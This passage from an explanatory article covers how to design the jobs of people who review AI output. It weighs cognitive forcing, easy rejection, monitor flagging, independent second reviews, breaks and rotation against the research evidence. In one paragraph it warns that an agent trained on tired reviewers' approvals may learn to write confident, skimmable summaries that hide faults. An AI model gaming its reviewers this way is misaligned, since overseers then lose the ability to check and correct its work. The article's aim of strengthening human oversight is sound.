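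Buçinca has since tried to support people's motivation instead of forcing them to think. One system, designed to improve either the accuracy of decisions or learning about the subject, learned from data which kind of AI help to offer to which people. People using the more successful versions performed better and enjoyed the task more than those who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. This is one of the few results to cover both enjoyment and performance. However, different versions worked for different groups, and the tasks were decisions with AI advice rather than months of review.

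### Who does the extra work?

Leaving reviewers part of the job can also keep them involved. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts, all with an AI's suggested solution. Those who also saw a partial explanation, and had to work out the rest, relied less on wrong suggestions than those who saw no explanation. According to *AI Watchdog*, however, showing the complete solution worked even better. It also cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if they made checking easier than doing the task from scratch. Leaving gaps for reviewers to fill can therefore be less effective than making the work easy to check.

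Extra work does the most harm when only reviewers who object have to do it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,784 people to versions of a realistic annotation task, in which they checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to supply a correction for every error they flagged made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The researchers didn't measure motivation, but the extra typing probably explains the result, since anyone who wants to finish sooner will prefer the quicker answer.

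Rejecting an output should take a reviewer no more effort than approving it. The task can let reviewers reject with one click and leave the repair to someone else, or it can require a short reason for approvals as well as rejections. One-click rejection makes it harder to tell a real objection from a guess, so the employer needs to track how often reviewers reject good outputs. But it should not punish individual mistakes, because reviewers who expect blame for a check that finds nothing wrong have a reason to let doubtful outputs through.

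A reviewer's rejection also has to have an effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which the agent can ignore, from a gate that prevents it from continuing. In the snowshoe factory experiment, students who could overrule the AI saw more value in the task than those who had to obey it, which suggests that real authority may help motivation as well as safety.

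Beck and colleagues found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else they measured. People who were sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall. An employer could use such a survey to choose reviewers, although applicants would soon learn which answers get them hired.

### Showing reviewers what their corrections did

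Telling reviewers what happened to each correction would address the tutors' main complaint. The best experimental support for doing so is indirect. Image labellers who knew their work would be discarded were less accurate, and reviewers who hear nothing may get a similar impression. But no experiment described here compares reviewers' catch rates with and without this feedback.

Participants in the *Design Considerations* workshops wanted statistics on their impact, which might include how many students had passed thanks to a reviewer. Such a count would reward reviewers for changing grades, including grades that were already right. Replying to each comment would be safer, because explaining why an answer was kept teaches the reviewer as much as a correction does. But a company that collects 10,000 comments a month can't answer them all by hand.

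Training an AI agent directly on reviewers' decisions would give them immediate influence, but it can also spread the effects of their carelessness. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and a developer treats approval as success, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then see the agent respond to their decisions while its work became harder to check.

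### Choosing what to read

The tutors liked their filter because it let them concentrate on the conversations that interested them. Letting reviewers choose what to check may therefore help keep them motivated, but it risks leaving some material unchecked. In the grading workshops, some participants chose the tests that were easiest or most fun to check. If faults are more common in long, tedious conversations, reviewers who choose freely will miss more of them.

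An employer can limit the damage by letting reviewers choose only part of their queue and explaining why the rest matters. The dot-watching experiment suggests both would help reviewers accept a dull task, though not necessarily find more faults.

Employers can also send reviewers only the outputs most likely to be faulty. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them faulty, and an automated monitor flags 80 per cent of the faulty ones and 10 per cent of the rest. Reviewers receive 114 outputs, 16 of them faulty. At ten minutes each, that is 19 hours of reading instead of 167. One output in seven has a fault, instead of one in fifty. The reviewers therefore have more time for each output, are less likely to suffer from the low-prevalence effect, and more often see that they are good at the job.

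The monitor doesn't flag four of the faulty outputs, so reviewers never see them. Reviewers could look for them by reading a random sample of the 886 unflagged outputs, but they would have to read more than 200, on average, for each fault they found. That would be tedious, but it is the only way to learn what the monitor misses. Flags may also make reviewers trust unflagged outputs.

Showing reviewers the AI's own confidence doesn't seem to be enough. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on reliance, lists displaying the AI's uncertainty as having no effect, but cognitive forcing and second opinions as helpful. Flagging the cases that people should work out themselves may be more promising. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) mathematically models people who either follow the AI or work a case out independently. In the model, working independently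 only on flagged cases does better than doing so on every case, because people don't spend effort where the AI is probably right. However, the model assumes that the flag takes no effort to produce and arrives before anyone starts work, and the study involved no real reviewers.

### Breaks and rotation

Breaks have good support only for keeping people attentive during long watches. They countered the decline in Mackworth's clock test, so they should help anyone who watches for rare faults for hours, but they probably won't restore interest lost over months. Two 20-minute breaks in a 400-minute shift also leave a tenth less time for each report, unless the employer assigns fewer reports.

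Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shared shifts for long-running jobs, and rotation between tasks, including between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same work. Rotation could preserve skill. In one version of the mathematical model, the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. Working alone, people who trained independently would be right 85 per cent of the time, but those who trained by following the AI would be right only 78 per cent of the time. If a company's reviewers do nothing but approve the AI's output, the AI may eventually do better without them.

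But rotation could also hurt motivation, since people in the office-task experiments by Wu, Liu and colleagues lost interest when they went from working with AI to working alone. Moving reviewers to a different kind of work, such as helping users or fixing the faults found in review, might avoid that contrast. Nobody seems to have tested either arrangement on people who review AI output.

### A second pair of eyes

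If two reviewers each catch 60 per cent of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84 per cent. But each may relax because the other is there. If one reviewer's catch rate falls to 40 per cent and the other's to 30, the pair catches 58 per cent, slightly less than one careful reviewer would alone. A second reviewer who can see that the first has approved the work has even more reason to relax, so the second review should be done without seeing the first one's decision.

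Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a scheme in which one person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, another person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. They simulated the scheme by recombining over 41,000 existing human judgements from ten sets of tasks, such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In all ten sets, the scheme was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It needed a tiebreaker in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

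The scheme was worse, however, at catching AI errors. When the AI was wrong, the scheme's final answers were correct about 12 percentage points less often than those of people who had received the AI's advice, though they were correct about 10 points more often when the AI was right. People tend to stick to their first opinion. Those who initially disagreed with the AI rejected its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time but adopted its right ones only 34 per cent of the time. Tiebreakers had no first opinion to defend and often made the same mistake as the AI.

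The AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. With these figures, the scheme stops being worthwhile if accepting a wrong AI answer does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. It may therefore suit a company that wants more accurate labels, but not one that wants to stop an agent from deleting databases. The first person's job is more interesting under the scheme because they make a judgement instead of approving one, but Berger and colleagues had no data on motivation.

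*EduPanel* (2026) is another example of people keeping to their own opinions. Experts who were rating teaching videos also checked an AI system's ratings, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44 per cent of these errors, with a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, but rarely changed their own ratings. Sticking to their own ratings protected them from many of the AI's mistakes, but would also have kept them from benefiting when it was right.

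Mitchell and colleagues add that a reviewer shouldn't be someone who gains from approval. That rules out the usual arrangement with coding agents, in which the person who wants the job finished also approves each step. A separate reviewer would cost too much for ordinary commands, but a company could require one before an agent changes a live system.

### What each design has going for it

An employer could start by finding out what is wrong with the reviewer's current job. *Applying Job Design Criteria for Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (Hamouche, Dettling and Wäfler, 2025) describes high, medium and low scores on ten features of AI-supported work. For example, a job scores low on "task identity" if people perform isolated actions without seeing how these fit into a complete task, as happens with most permission prompts. Nobody has yet checked whether jobs with higher scores produce better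 work.

| Design | Best evidence | What it measured | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the AI's answer | Buçinca and colleagues | Errors caught, and opinions of the system | People also reject good suggestions |
| Ask about the AI's assumptions | Ghosh and colleagues | Overreliance and mental effort | Further questions add nothing |
| Leave part of the work to the reviewer | *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* | Reliance on wrong suggestions | Checking becomes harder than it needs to be |
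| Make rejecting as easy as approving | Beck and colleagues | Errors caught | More false alarms |
| Give reviewers power to overrule | Snowshoe factory experiment | Motivation | Reviewers overrule good outputs |
| Show the effect of corrections | Faas and colleagues | Sense of mastery | Needless corrections |
| Let reviewers choose items | Faas and colleagues | Tutors' opinions | Dull items go unread |
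| Send only flagged items | *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* | Neither (a mathematical model) | Nobody sees what the monitor misses |
| Take breaks | Mackworth's clock test | Signals detected | Less time for each item |
| Rotate tasks | No direct test | Neither | Unaided work seems duller afterwards |
| Add an independent judgement | Berger and colleagues | Accuracy | More AI errors get through |

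### A job for annotators

For example, an annotator might earn an hourly wage for comparing pairs of answers to medical questions. Before seeing the answers, the annotator reads the question and notes two or three facts that a good answer must get right. The two answers then appear together, and the annotator can mark both as wrong with one click. The annotator picks which medical subjects to cover each week, after hearing what the ratings are for, and takes a short break every half-hour. On Fridays, a colleague goes over the planted errors that the annotator missed and any guideline changes prompted by annotators' comments.

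Experiments on other tasks support three parts of this job. Deciding first helped people resist wrong suggestions about meals, people flagged more wrong emissions figures when they didn't have to correct them, and rest helped people who were watching a clock. It is conjecture that these results apply to comparing two long answers, particularly because the annotator has no single AI suggestion to resist. Explaining the purpose of the work may only increase the number of ratings, as it did with the image labellers. Self-determination theory predicts that annotators will stay willing to do the work if they can choose their subjects and talk through the errors they missed, but it is also conjecture that they would then catch a larger share of errors.

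### A job for auditors

In one possible design, an auditor reads 40 conversations a week between customers and a company's AI assistant, spending half an hour on each. An automated monitor picks 25, ten are chosen at random, and the auditor picks the other five. A second auditor reads four of the 40 without seeing the first auditor's verdicts. Each fault goes to a named engineer, who has a week to fix it or explain why not, and the first auditor sees the reply. The first auditor spends the rest of the week answering customers without AI.

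Less of this job's design is based on evidence. The tutors liked choosing conversations and sharing them with colleagues, but that is the opinion of eight people. The case for flagged conversations comes from arithmetic and a mathematical model, and the benefit of an independent second reading comes from recombined data on much simpler judgements. The split between 25, ten and five is a guess, as is the idea that working with customers would maintain the auditor's skills and interest.

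The engineers' replies are also untested, but they address the tutors' complaint, which a new screen couldn't fix. A company with 100 auditors could arrange replies for a randomly chosen half of them and, after six months, compare the two groups' catch rates and false alarm rates on planted errors. The planted errors should be of kinds the engineers haven't discussed in their replies. Otherwise, the company will be measuring what the auditors have learned about particular faults instead of how carefully they read.
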